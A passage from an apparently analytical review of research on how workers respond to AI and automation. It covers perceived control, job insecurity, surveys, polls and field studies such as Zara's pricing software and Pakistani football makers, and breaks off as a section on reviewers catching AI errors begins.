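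An accurate message can also go out of date. In 2023, Arntz and colleagues noted that the effects of tools such as ChatGPT were still largely unknown. An insurer that quoted the robot study to its claims handlers in late 2026 would mislead them, even though the finding is real, because the study does not cover AI agents that process claims or the recent fall in claims-adjuster jobs.

The claim that a system is an assistant is harder to check than a claim about research, because it partly depends on what the employer intends. Clauson points out that a bank could use the same AI to help its loan staff or to replace them. If the employer has not yet decided what to do with the time saved, telling workers that the system will assist them is a prediction about the employer's own behaviour. An honest manager could say that nobody has decided and give a date for the decision. The manager could also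 make the reassurance true by committing to, for example, no compulsory redundancies for two years. Such a commitment would change workers' prospects, whereas Clauson's supportive email gave them nothing to hold the bank to.

Accurate information will also sometimes increase fear. About 55% of the people shown a risk figure in Golin and Rauh's experiment had estimated a lower one. An employer who shares only comforting evidence about automation can mislead staff even if all of it is true.

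## Surveys of employees: autonomy, job insecurity and use of AI

Employee surveys can include people whose employers already use AI, so the threat to their jobs and the controls they have are real, unlike in an experiment that asks participants to imagine being loan officers. But survey researchers can't assign people secure jobs or considerate managers, which makes it harder to tell causes from effects.

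### Believing that technology could do the job

Godollei's 2022 dissertation, which led to a 2023 article with James Beck, comes closest to testing how control affects workers who think a machine could do their work. She separates three judgements. *Perceived automatability* is the belief that technology can do one's work, *job insecurity* concerns what this means for one's job prospects, and *performance optimism* is the expectation that the technology will improve one's performance.

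Two claims handlers might agree that AI agents prepare claims as well as they do, but one might expect to lose her job while the other expects to have more time for difficult cases. A third might expect to have more time for difficult cases at first and lose her job later, and might work faster and better until then.

Godollei predicted that control at work would weaken perceived automatability's link to job insecurity and strengthen its link to performance optimism. A survey of 500 people and an experiment with 194 broadly supported her predictions. Control seems to change what people conclude from a machine's abilities, even if they don't doubt those abilities.

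Control at work includes much more than the power to edit an AI's output. Godollei argues that it lets people limit the harm from automation and use its benefits. A claims handler who can choose her work might move to complex claims before the simple ones are automated. People with a lot of control also tend to have senior jobs that are harder to replace, so those in the survey may have been right to worry less. The sample of 194 people is also small for showing that one factor changes the effect of another.

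Godollei also surveyed 244 employees about how they respond to the threat of automation. Those whose jobs were objectively easier to automate were more likely to feel insecure if they had a large gap in their skills. Insecure employees did more to develop their skills and explore other careers. But Golin and Rauh's experiment suggests that fear may accompany such efforts without causing them.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) describes a similar split. The most worried workers were those who relied on AI for some tasks but saw little or no productivity gain. In Godollei's terms, they had seen that AI could do part of their job but had little reason for performance optimism. Workers who reported the largest gains were relatively optimistic about their job security, and 14% of them said they had become more likely to ask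 for a raise. However, this group made up only 6% of the sample, and confident people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Two paths from the same technology

Several studies published in 2026 measure two reactions to AI at once: it makes employees feel more autonomous or capable, but it also makes them anxious.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *How does organizational AI adoption affect employees’ job crafting behaviors?*, surveyed 487 employees of five Chinese companies once a month from April to June 2025. The outcome was *job crafting*, the changes people make to their own work. Approach crafting means taking on more, for example by giving opinions on important issues, and avoidance crafting means withdrawing from unpleasant tasks or people.

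The other study, Mao and Zhou's *The double-edged mechanism of organizational AI adoption on employee creativity* (2026), surveyed 400 employees of Chinese organisations twice, a month apart. Instead of autonomy, it measured their confidence in using AI, and it asked them to rate their own creativity.

| Link | Liu and colleagues | Mao and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption to autonomy or confidence | 0.12 | 0.36 |
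| Autonomy or confidence to the outcome | 0.37 (approach crafting) | 0.35 (creativity) |
| Whole path through autonomy or confidence | 0.044 | 0.123 |
| AI adoption to anxiety | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Anxiety to the outcome | 0.15 (avoidance crafting) | −0.25 (creativity) |
| Whole path through anxiety | 0.040 | −0.092 |

In the first study, employees who rated their company's AI adoption one point higher on a five-point scale rated their anxiety 0.26 points higher on average. Each extra point of anxiety went with 0.15 points more avoidance crafting, so an extra point of adoption went with only 0.04 points more avoidance crafting through anxiety. The paths in the second study are larger but nearly cancel out, and the correlation between AI adoption and creativity was only 0.03. Researchers who measured only adoption and creativity would have concluded that AI made no difference.

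The first study found almost no correlation (0.03) between employees' anxiety about AI and how much autonomy they felt it gave them. This suggests that feeling more in control at work does not calm people's fears about AI, so an employer could give staff more say over their daily work without making them less afraid.

Mao and Zhou have the most precise figures on whether managers can weaken the link between AI adoption and fear of replacement. They asked employees to rate their managers on *empowering leadership*, which includes sharing decisions with staff and trusting them to work independently. The link was 0.54 among employees who gave their managers low ratings and 0.17 among those who gave high ratings.

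However, employees with empowering managers were not less anxious overall (the correlation between empowering leadership and anxiety was −0.007). Since the link between AI adoption and anxiety was weaker among these employees, they must have been less anxious than others where adoption was high and more anxious where it was low. Calculated roughly from the coefficients, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation in each case. Ratings of leadership were also almost unrelated to perceived AI adoption, confidence and creativity. This is unusual, because people who think well of their manager tend to rate other things at work more highly too, so the finding needs replicating.

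Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern for companies that share knowledge about AI, such as through training and forums. Among employees who reported a lot of sharing, the path through anxiety almost disappeared and the path through autonomy grew to 0.156. But perceived knowledge sharing and perceived AI adoption had a correlation of 0.81, so few employees can have reported a lot of one and little of the other. The result may reflect only that autonomy rises faster, and anxiety more slowly, once a company uses a lot of AI.

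Avoidance can also be higher among people who like the technology. For *Perceived AI support and work outcomes*, Willemsen, Hopp and colleagues (2026) questioned 695 office and knowledge workers in Germany who used AI, in a single survey in June 2024. Those who found AI more supportive did more approach crafting (0.63) and, against the researchers' prediction, more avoidance crafting (0.30). One avoidance item was "I make sure that my work is mentally less intense". People who did more avoidance crafting were more inclined to leave their jobs (0.42), though overall those who found AI supportive were no more or less inclined to leave.

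Willemsen and colleagues had anticipated that people might use AI to hand over exhausting tasks. For someone who reviews an AI's output, the exhausting task may be careful checking. This would fit the reassurance prediction, that people who feel comfortable with a system check it less, but the survey had no questions about checking.

### What the questionnaires leave open

None of these three studies measured whether employees accepted AI. Liu and colleagues included a question about avoidance in their survey, but it concerns working in a way that avoids other people, not AI. They acknowledge that their scale has no content specific to AI.

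The 21 questions in their anxiety scale cover worries about learning to use AI and about the systems themselves as well as fear of replacement, so an employee who dreads a training course could score as high as one who expects to be dismissed. Mao and Zhou used six questions about replacement, but a person who feels safe in her own job could still agree with one of them, "I am afraid that an AI technique may replace humans", which also appears in the longer scale.

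Researchers could ask narrower questions. KU Leuven (2023) describes a scale that separates the fear that a whole occupation will disappear from the fear that it will change significantly. A claims handler, for example, might expect insurers to keep employing handlers but expect the work to consist of approving summaries. The scale also distinguishes an occupation from a job with a particular employer. Wu (2026), in *Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation*, measured anxiety about AI separately from job insecurity among 530 employees in China. More anxious employees felt less secure, and insecurity went with lower well-being.

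AI adoption was also measured subjectively, through employees' ratings of statements such as "My company has been involved in the adoption of AI technology". Liu and colleagues' participants worked for only five companies, and differences between colleagues' ratings may reflect how much they notice AI as well as how much they use it. Someone who already fears replacement may pay more attention to each new tool, in which case anxiety raises perceived adoption instead of the other way round.

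Surveying people over several months only partly shows whether adopting AI makes them more anxious. Liu and colleagues measured adoption in the first month, autonomy and anxiety in the second, and job crafting in the third. They measured each only once, so they couldn't see whether anyone became more anxious after the company adopted AI. A stronger design would measure anxiety before and after an AI system is introduced and compare staff who got it early with staff who got it later.

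Each participant also answered all the questions in their study. Someone who is cheerful, or who tends to agree with statements, will score high on several scales, which creates correlations that have nothing to do with AI. Willemsen and colleagues found very strong links between approach crafting and both job satisfaction (0.71) and work engagement (0.78). But everyone answered in one sitting, and a person who says she tries to learn new things at work is likely to say she is full of energy there too. The researchers also dropped four negatively worded questions about AI because the answers didn't fit with the rest. They had good statistical reasons, but the remaining questions about AI support were all favourable to it.

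Both teams checked for this bias with a test that looks for a single factor behind most of the variation in answers. The largest factor explained 22% of the variation in Liu and colleagues' study and 26% in Willemsen and colleagues', well below the usual limit of 50%. The test detects only severe bias, so passing it doesn't rule out milder bias. Ratings by supervisors or records of how employees used AI would be better.

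### Where software developers want to keep control

The survey of Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues came closer to measuring acceptance. The researchers emailed 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses and analysed the 448 left after removing incomplete, careless or uninformative ones. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply and to write enough to be included.

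How much automation developers accepted depended heavily on the task. The typical developer would let AI produce the work in coding, testing and running infrastructure, but wanted to approve it. They wanted only suggestions for design and planning, and for work with people such as mentoring. The odds of accepting a higher level of automation were 58% lower for design and planning than for writing code, and 67% lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication. One developer wrote that "Mentoring and onboarding shouldn't be done by an AI". Others thought AI lacked the judgement for decisions that are hard to reverse.

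By contrast, the odds were 67% higher for testing, code review and security than for writing code. Many developers saw AI as an extra safeguard in this work, though they usually wanted to keep the final say. So the tasks they were most willing to hand over included much of the checking. That is sensible if the AI catches faults that people miss, but a developer who lets one AI write the code and another test it will depend on both when she approves the result.

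The links with accountability and with identifying with a task were fairly small. Developers who felt more accountable had 18% lower odds of letting AI produce the work. One said of code review, "marking my approval puts my name on it". Developers who identified more strongly with a task had 22% lower odds of letting AI go ahead without approval, while those who found a task more mentally demanding had 20% higher odds of doing so. Errors may be hardest to spot in demanding tasks, so people may give up the final check where it is most useful.

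Developers with more experience of AI tools accepted more automation. They may have learned what AI does well, or people who like delegating may gain more experience because they use AI more. The same uncertainty applies to any claim that staff will come to accept a tool once they use it. The sample also excluded developers with no AI experience. All the measures of tasks and developers together explained only 7% of the variation in accepted automation. Consistent but unmeasured differences between people explained much more, and these could include how much each person feared for their job.

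AI may be able to do the work that developers identify with and want to keep. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks from occupations they knew well, and used patents to estimate which tasks AI could do or speed up. Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed tasks more with relationships and emotional awareness. An employer that automates everything it can could therefore remove the parts of a job that make people feel autonomous, even without cutting any jobs. The survey did not measure how workers reacted when AI took over the tasks.

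### When AI advises, decides or manages

Workers also mean different things by control depending on the AI's role. Lee and colleagues interviewed their 16 participants at work for about 90 minutes each and had them demonstrate the systems they used. The researchers identified three roles for the AI.

| Role of the AI | Who worked with it | What control would mean for them |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant: recommends, and the worker decides | Six doctors | Adjusting the AI's support to their own expertise |
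| Arbiter: decides, and the worker explains the decision | Five bank staff | Adding circumstances the system missed and having the case changed |
| Manager: directs work or sets the expected choice | Five people, from restaurant crew to a recruiting director | Seeing and challenging the rules that allocate work over time |

The doctors could already overrule the AI, so they asked for help judging when to do so. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when it was less reliable because the image quality was poor or the patient was unlike those in its training data. He also thought that experts and trainees needed different explanations. Feeling more in control would not give the doctors this information.

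The bank staff wanted to know which changes to an application might lead to approval. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could not explain why to them. A button to accept or reject the wording of the refusal letter would not have helped him.

People whose work the AI directed cared less about changing a single assignment than about finding out why the same assignments kept recurring. A supply chain analyst, however, complained that workers who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work. More control for one worker can therefore mean less for a colleague, a problem that does not arise in experiments where each person adjusts her own forecast.

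In these interviews, every doctor worked with an AI assistant and every banker with an AI arbiter, so some of the differences may come from the professions, such as doctors' training and legal duties, rather than from the AI's role. The interviews help explain what "control" can mean in a survey question, but they can't show which role workers would accept most readily.

Employees may also care whether a human is involved in decisions about them. *Governing algorithms, empowering people* (Patnaik, Gnankob and Nanda, 2026) surveyed 290 employees in India whose employers used AI in human resources, for example to rate performance or recommend promotions. Those who reported more human involvement trusted the AI more and felt less stress from technology, and lower stress was associated with more autonomy. But the survey measured what employees believed about human involvement, not whether anyone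 corrected a wrong rating, so an employer could gain the same trust by appointing a reviewer who approves everything.

### Worry and use in national polls

The employee studies above mostly recruited people through companies, online panels or a single employer, so they can't show how common fear of AI is in a whole country. Polls with random samples measure this better, but they rarely include questions about control.

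Ipsos (2026) surveyed 1,533 people in June 2026 for the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group. It found that 67% expected AI to make the worker experience worse and 30% expected AI to improve it. The question asked about workplaces across the economy, not the respondent's own job. It described the bad outcome as "eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers", so people who feared only redundancy and people who feared only greater pressure would choose the same answer. According to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026), about three in ten workers used AI at work at least weekly, and many of them were graduates or earned more than $100,000 a year.

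Pew Research Center asked American adults in 2024 and again in June 2026 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The share who said yes rose from 61% to 73% among those under 30, and from 69% to 72% among those aged 50 to 64. This question is again about the country. In Pew's *Workers’ views of AI use in the workplace*, 52% of workers said they felt worried about the future use of AI in the workplace, 36% hopeful, 33% overwhelmed and 29% excited. These add up to 150%, which means many workers must have had more than one feeling, as we would expect from the studies of two paths.

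A March 2026 survey by the American non-profit Jobs for the Future (JFF) found that opinion of AI had worsened. HR Dive reports that 44% of more than 3,000 people thought AI did more harm than good to their chances of finding a job, building wealth and living well, while 38% thought it did more good. A year earlier, optimists had outnumbered pessimists. Over the same period, the share of workers who said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI fell from 45% to 36%, according to The National CIO Review's *Workers Grow More Uneasy About AI as Employer Support Declines*. Falling support may have worsened opinion, but the spread of AI to less willing users could explain both changes.

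JFF also cites one of the few large surveys that measure workers' influence, the American Job Quality Study, which it ran with Gallup and others. Workers who said they had a lot of influence over how their workplace used technology such as AI were more than twice as likely to report high job satisfaction as those who said they had none. But senior staff usually have more influence, better pay and safer jobs, any of which could make them more satisfied, so the comparison can't show that giving workers a say over AI would increase their satisfaction.

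Employer reviews on Glassdoor show a similar difference by rank. In *Why office workers are turning against AI* (2026), the journalist Brian Merchant describes Glassdoor's analysis of comments that mention AI. The share that were positive fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, while people in director-level jobs or higher were among the most positive. Merchant concludes that how people feel about AI at work depends on how much power they have, and that they need enough to decide when to use it and to feel safe from replacement, surveillance or worse working conditions.

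The reasons reviewers gave partly support Merchant. Replacement was the most common complaint, at 20%, followed by having to use AI tools, at 14%. Claims adjusters' comments were almost all negative, and Claims Journal quotes one who said that the company tracked and forced individual use. But software engineers were also more positive than negative, and many of them have no authority over others. Bosses may also like AI because it suits the emails and memos they write, and Merchant himself adds that they are less likely to be punished for its mistakes. The decline since 2019 may also partly reflect a change in what reviewers mean by "AI", because ChatGPT did not exist then.

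Whether people use AI is better evidence of acceptance than their opinions of it, but people avoid AI for many reasons. Fortune (2026) reports a survey of workers who had AI tools at work and didn't use them. Of these, 46% preferred to keep working as they did, and about four in ten each cited ethical objections, data privacy concerns or doubts that AI could help with their work. About a quarter had tried AI at work and not found it helpful. More control over the output might persuade some workers who doubt that AI can help, but it would not address ethical objections. For workers who prefer their present way of working, the most welcome form of control may be the right to refuse AI.

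Headline figures on resistance to AI can even include enthusiasts. In the survey behind Fortune's report on sabotage, 29% of employees, and 44% of the youngest generation, admitted to undermining their company's AI strategy. This included deliberately producing poor work, but also using unapproved AI tools and entering confidential information into public ones. An employee who secretly uses a banned chatbot may want more AI at work.

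## Case studies and field trials of automation in workplaces

Workplace records show what staff did with a system, which may differ from what they would say in a survey. In most of the studies below, acceptance means *adherence*, or how often people follow a system's recommendation when they are free to reject it. Many of the systems are simpler than today's AI agents and only recommend a price or a choice of drinks. But the people using them were doing their own paid jobs, unlike the volunteers who forecast test scores.

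### Robots on the factory floor

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two American factories where workers received robots very differently. At a New Hampshire company that makes cutting tools, Sam Sayer had worked in factories for years before he saw a robot, and he now teaches his colleagues to use them. Operators there can move into more skilled, better-paid jobs supporting the production process. At an aerospace manufacturer in Ohio, the company gave its robot a name to make the new "teammate" more welcome, but this didn't help. Some workers thought the robot threatened the core of their job as machine operators. Others found that it often stopped and that they could load and unload parts faster themselves.

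The New Hampshire workers could earn more by learning the machines, while the Ohio workers had a robot that did the job worse than they did. Either difference could explain the outcome, and each account is only a paragraph long. The Ohio workers who rejected the robot for being slow were not showing algorithm aversion, because people did the job better.

The blog post *Being Able To “Outsmart” Technology Is Important To Workers* describes research from ISM University of Management and Economics at two manufacturers whose robots regularly malfunctioned. Workers found ways round the faults to keep the line running. They also mocked the robots and nicknamed them, sometimes after silly cartoon characters. The researchers think the mockery eased workers' fear of losing their jobs and that outsmarting the robots made the work feel more meaningful.

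The workers' acceptance depends on the machines working poorly, so it could disappear as the machines improve. The poor performance probably also made the workers attentive, since people watch a machine they expect to jam. But a jammed robot is obvious, whereas a claims summary that cites the wrong storm looks like a correct one.

### Clearance prices at Zara

The Spanish fashion chain Zara holds a clearance sale of ten to twelve weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country decides the price cuts, usually weekly, with help from a small committee. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how these managers used software that forecasts demand and recommends prices meant to maximize revenue.

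A 2008 pilot of the software in two countries raised Zara's clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it country by country but left the final decision to managers, because it considered human oversight important. Managers in countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the software but could overrule it, while franchise managers could ignore it altogether. Zara expected managers to follow the recommendations voluntarily because they earned more when they brought in more revenue, but many didn't follow them in the 2010 winter sale.

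| | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Effect of one more price to decide in a product group | 2.6 percentage points more likely to deviate | 1.5 percentage points less likely to deviate |

Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. Before the software arrived, their rule of thumb was to cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and they merged price categories to have fewer prices to set. The software recommended prices to maximize revenue, which can be highest when some clothes remain unsold. Managers deviated more often when stock was going to last longer, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that they were still following the old rule. Leftover clothes are easier to notice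 than lost revenue, which has to be calculated.

Dietvorst and colleagues found in the laboratory that people choose an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output. Zara's managers could change every price, but the franchise managers still rejected more than half of the recommendations, which shows that staff can have the final say over a system and still not trust it. This doesn't contradict the laboratory result, because Zara never tried a version without overrides, which the managers might have disliked even more.

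When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores deviated more, while franchise managers deviated slightly less. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the first group, who all worked at headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves to their peers, while franchise managers found it easier to leave the work to the software. The franchise result is only weakly significant, but it illustrates a familiar risk for oversight. If a claims handler approves more of the agents' proposals when files pile up, she checks them least when she is busiest, such as the day after a big storm.

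### A number that managers could understand

Zara changed the software's screen twice to persuade managers to follow the software. In summer 2011, Zara began to show them the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, as a score from 0 to 100. This had no reliable effect. In summer 2012, it added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with managers of Zara's own stores, and stayed higher in the next three sales.

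The two changes let managers see how they were doing by the measure that mattered to Zara and to their own pay, but gave them no more power over prices. The placebo sliders on social media, by contrast, gave people only the appearance of control.

The evidence for the effect is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because Zara changed the screen for everyone at once. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used Zara's own stores as a comparison group, but those managers had helped to improve the software, and their adherence may have been following a different trend. Adherence rose by 15 points in the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 5 points in the quarter who had followed it most. Some of that pattern would appear without a new screen, because people with unusually low or high scores in one season tend to be closer to average in the next, but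 this can't explain the rise in average adherence.

Revenue from the sales improved between 2010 and 2013. But the study looked at why managers deviated and didn't test whether their deviations were mistakes. A manager who cut the price of coats because she had seen a forecast of warm weather would therefore count as resisting change.

### Vending machines in Tokyo

Kawaguchi (2021), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran a field experiment with a company that operates drinks machines in the Tokyo area. Each week his algorithm recommended products for each machine, then used that week's sales to improve its next recommendation. This increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers did not follow the advice, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023).

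Although the workers had an incentive to increase sales, the main reason they gave for ignoring the algorithm was the extra work of replacing old drinks with new ones, according to an earlier summary, HKUST (2022). A claims handler whose AI agents request an extra document for every claim might object for the same reason, and a friendlier interface wouldn't help her.

High-performing workers were more likely to ignore the algorithm's advice. Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict how well new products would sell and built their predictions into the algorithm's starting point. Some workers now followed the advice, and high performers were more likely to do so, but the gain in adherence was small.

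Cheng and Chouldechova's online participants became no more willing to use a model when they could change its inputs, but they had no special knowledge of the task. The vending-machine workers did, which may be why they responded better. Another possible explanation is that the algorithm, once it incorporated their predictions, probably recommended more of the drinks they would have stocked anyway, which would have made its advice easier to follow.

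Workers in the experiment also cooperated more with the algorithm after giving it what they knew. The algorithm only chose the drinks, so the company still needed people to fill the machines. Workers might have shared less of what they knew if the algorithm had been likely to take over the whole job.

### When overruling the system pays

A car parts retailer tested whether letting merchants override its software increased profits. The software recommended removing certain products from certain stores, and merchants could keep them. For each of roughly 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchant in the rest. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased profits on products whose sales were still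 growing but reduced them on mature and declining products.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) notes in a review of such studies that merchants may do better with growing products because the software has little sales history to work from. The review also describes an Alibaba algorithm that told warehouse workers which box to use for an order. It did not account for items that fold or squash, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. Other workers may have switched to larger boxes to save effort. A record of overrides would show both as disagreement, although only the smaller boxes improved on the algorithm's choice.

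*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later trial at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out the stock. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The two trials don't establish that people should correct an algorithm's inputs and leave its output alone, because they concerned different decisions, and that alone could explain why the merchants helped in one and did harm in the other.

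The value of a veto seems to depend on what information the person has that the system lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues limited how far people could move a forecast. An employer could instead limit the cases in which people may overrule the system. For example, it could let claims handlers overrule the system freely on a new kind of policy but ask for a second opinion on routine ones. This would protect accuracy, though experienced staff might resent losing discretion over the cases they know best.

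These questions become more pressing when approval is optional. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price the vast majority of products at Zalando, a large European online retailer, while managers monitor the prices and can override them. This arrangement is level 4 on the five-level scale from Choudhuri and colleagues. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at Zalando to measure how the overrides affect the company's performance.

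### Overruling the system to look skilled

People may also overrule a system because of what others will think of them. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which low-skill workers have worse information than the algorithm and should always follow it, while high-skill workers have better information and should sometimes overrule it. Overruling the algorithm therefore gives an employer some reason to think a worker is skilled. Low-skill workers also overrule it to appear skilled, which makes their forecasts worse.

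In the model, people can over-correct an algorithm without distrusting it, so even a claims handler who believes the agents are nearly always right might over-correct them. Zara's managers at headquarters may have acted on a similar impulse when they had many prices to set.

In a field experiment on the freelance site Upwork, 450 people sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. They knew that a human resources specialist would evaluate them and that the best could win better-paid work. Some evaluators saw only each worker's accuracy, while others also saw how often the worker had changed an answer to match the AI. Concern about how relying on the AI would look deterred workers from using it. An employer who monitors how staff use AI could therefore make them use it less, or use it where nobody can see. This may partly explain the hidden use of unapproved tools that was counted as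 resistance in the survey behind Fortune's report on sabotage.

### Football makers in Pakistan

Workers can also resist a technology because it would cost them money. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) invented a way to cut material for footballs with less waste. They gave it to randomly selected manufacturers in Sialkot, a centre of football production in Pakistan. Nearly all the firms stood to benefit, but few had adopted it after 15 months.

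The firms typically paid cutters and printers by the piece. Atkin and colleagues explain that these workers gained nothing when the firm wasted less material, and that the new technique slowed them down, at least initially. Suppose a cutter earns 1 rupee a piece and cuts 1,000 pieces a day. If each piece took 10% longer with the new technique, he would cut about 910 pieces and lose about 90 rupees a day. If the owner saved half a rupee of material on each piece, the owner would gain about 455 rupees a day. The owner could raise the cutter's rate enough to make up the loss and still be far better off, but unless he does, the cutter is right to keep using the old method.

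The researchers then ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the technology. In some of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they could use it. The offer significantly increased adoption. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, reports that adoption was not clearly related to the ability of employees or managers, the size of the firm or the quality of its footballs.

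The payment may have worked both by making up for some of the workers' lost earnings and by leading them to demonstrate the technique to the owner, who might not have known how effective it was. An owner who wants to know whether a new method is any good will probably ask his cutter, and a cutter who expects to lose money by it has a reason to say it isn't.

An AI system that learns from staff depends on them in much the same way. A handler who expects her corrections to train her replacement has good reason to make few, or to leave out the explanations that would help the developers most. Her employer might then read the low number of corrections as a sign that the agents are accurate. This extrapolates from the football study, where the technique slowed the cutters but didn't make them redundant. A month's pay may compensate someone for a few slow weeks, but few people would accept it in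 return for losing their job.

Some automation improves a job without extra pay. A supermarket chain in Singapore had customers pay at machines, which left cashiers only to scan the shopping. *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers* reports that cashiers valued the change at 1.5% to 7.3% of their wages when choosing between hypothetical jobs. Their heart rates were 3.5% lower in the new job. Cashiers in converted stores liked the arrangement more than those in stores that had not yet changed. Experience may have won some over, but cashiers who disliked it could also have left. Faster service might later allow the chain to employ fewer cashiers, a risk that the study's measures of comfort and preference don't capture.

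### A promise of a say

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether offering workers influence makes them more positive about automation. The experiment was part of a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, which Ipsos ran in January 2024. Amazon sponsored the survey, though the researchers designed it and say they worked independently. Participants read about an invented technology called Alpha that their employer would give them. One group learned nothing more, another learned that they could give input on how best to use it, and a third learned that they would receive a bonus if it made them more productive. Everyone then rated from 1 to 5 how Alpha would affect their pay, job security, control over their work and other aspects of their jobs.

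The offer of input made no significant difference, and its estimated effect was slightly negative. With about 3,000 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected even a small benefit. The bonus improved ratings, including those for job security, although it came with no promise about keeping the job. The improvement was only 0.05 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations, so it is weak support for the researchers' advice that employers should show staff how they would benefit.

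Participants may have given the offer of input little weight because it was a single sentence from an imaginary employer. People whose past suggestions went unread would be right to ignore it. Participants may have discounted the bonus for the same reason. In the Pakistani study, where the money was real, a bonus had a clear effect on what firms did.

The survey partly fits this picture. Workers who felt valued by their employer expected more good from automation, as did those whose employer invested in their safety and comfort. Workers whose employer invested in their autonomy did not, after adjustment for the other factors. Autonomy may still matter by making people feel valued or satisfied, an effect the adjustment would hide. In every country, more workers expected automation to increase their control over their work than to reduce it. Workers were more doubtful about job security, and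 American workers were the only ones who expected more harm than good.

### Bargaining over algorithms in call centres

Unions and works councils can seek a different kind of influence, because an employer may have to reach an agreement with them. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compared call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Both companies used software to monitor staff remotely and plan their work. Such software can show managers how long each call lasted and schedule employees' breaks.

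In both countries, worker representatives protected employees' privacy and discretion. They drew on rights to take part in company decisions, data protection law and established cooperation between unions and management, though the sources of power they relied on differed between the two companies. Doellgast told Greco (2023) that legal rights are "crucial" if workers are to have a say in how employers use technology, and that countries can achieve this in different ways.

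Two cases can't show how often this succeeds. *Algorithmic Management*, a review of the research, cites studies in German manufacturing, retail and call centres in which works councils had real influence, and others in which they achieved little because few employees belonged to a union or collective bargaining was limited. Studies of an American call centre, Belgian warehouses and Canadian aluminium plants also point to the importance of strong unions. In *Algorithmic Governance, Power, and Social Dialogue in White-Collar Work in Norway*, Kuldova (2025) describes an unequal fight even in Norway, where unions are well established. Union representatives there face employers backed by large technology and auditing firms, which she calls "negotiating the impossible".

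It also matters when workers have a say. *Between control and participation*, a case study of a logistics company, divides the introduction of algorithmic management into three phases: setting its goals, producing the data and analysing them. A union that takes part in the first phase can argue that the software should even out workloads and shouldn't rank employees. An employee who gets a button to dispute her ranking has a say only after the company has made these decisions. That may be why the people managed by an AI in Lee and colleagues' interviews cared less about changing one assignment than about the rules behind the pattern of assignments.

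The call-centre study measured what representatives won for employees, but not whether the employees then used the software more willingly. Workers with strong protection might cooperate because they have less to fear, or they might refuse more often because refusing is safer.

### A share of the gains or a better screen

The evidence that real influence increases acceptance is strongest where money is involved. In Pakistan, paying workers led firms to adopt a technology they had left unused for 15 months, and random assignment makes it likely that the payment caused the change. Bargaining changed how employers used software, but its effect on acceptance is unknown. None of these studies tested a guarantee of redeployment or a promise of no redundancies, which workers who fear replacement would probably value most.

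Changing the interface can increase acceptance for longer than one might expect. After an extra number was added to their screens, Zara's managers followed the software more closely for the rest of the study period, about a year and a half. But these managers already had the final say over prices, and their pay rose with revenue. The added information may have worked because they had the power and the motive to act on it. The workers in Tokyo also had a financial incentive, but they ignored advice that meant more lifting and carrying.

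Gig workers usually have neither a union nor a secure job, so the design of the system may be most of what an employer can offer them quickly. In a randomised field trial, Kyung (*Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*) found that collaborative algorithmic control increased gig workers' earnings and made the work more rewarding in itself. Higher earnings could account for part of their satisfaction, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of the system's design from the effect of earning more.

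A trial that separated the effects of control over AI from those of job security would need an employer willing to vary each independently. An insurer could introduce the same AI agents at several sites, let claims handlers at some of them edit every payout, and guarantee handlers at others their jobs for two years. A year later, it could compare how often handlers at each site used the agents, how many wrong payouts they stopped and how many useful corrections they supplied. The guarantee would be expensive, which is one reason to expect employers to try letting handlers edit payouts first.

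## Experiments on whether people with the final say catch AI errors

Letting staff edit an AI's output may win their acceptance, but it protects customers only if staff change the wrong answers. Researchers test whether people do this by giving them the final say over advice that is sometimes wrong and recording what they change. None of these experiments put anyone's job at risk, although one had working teachers review the kind of marks they give at work.

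### Errors caught and correct answers spoiled

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of how people work with AI must measure both whether they catch its errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

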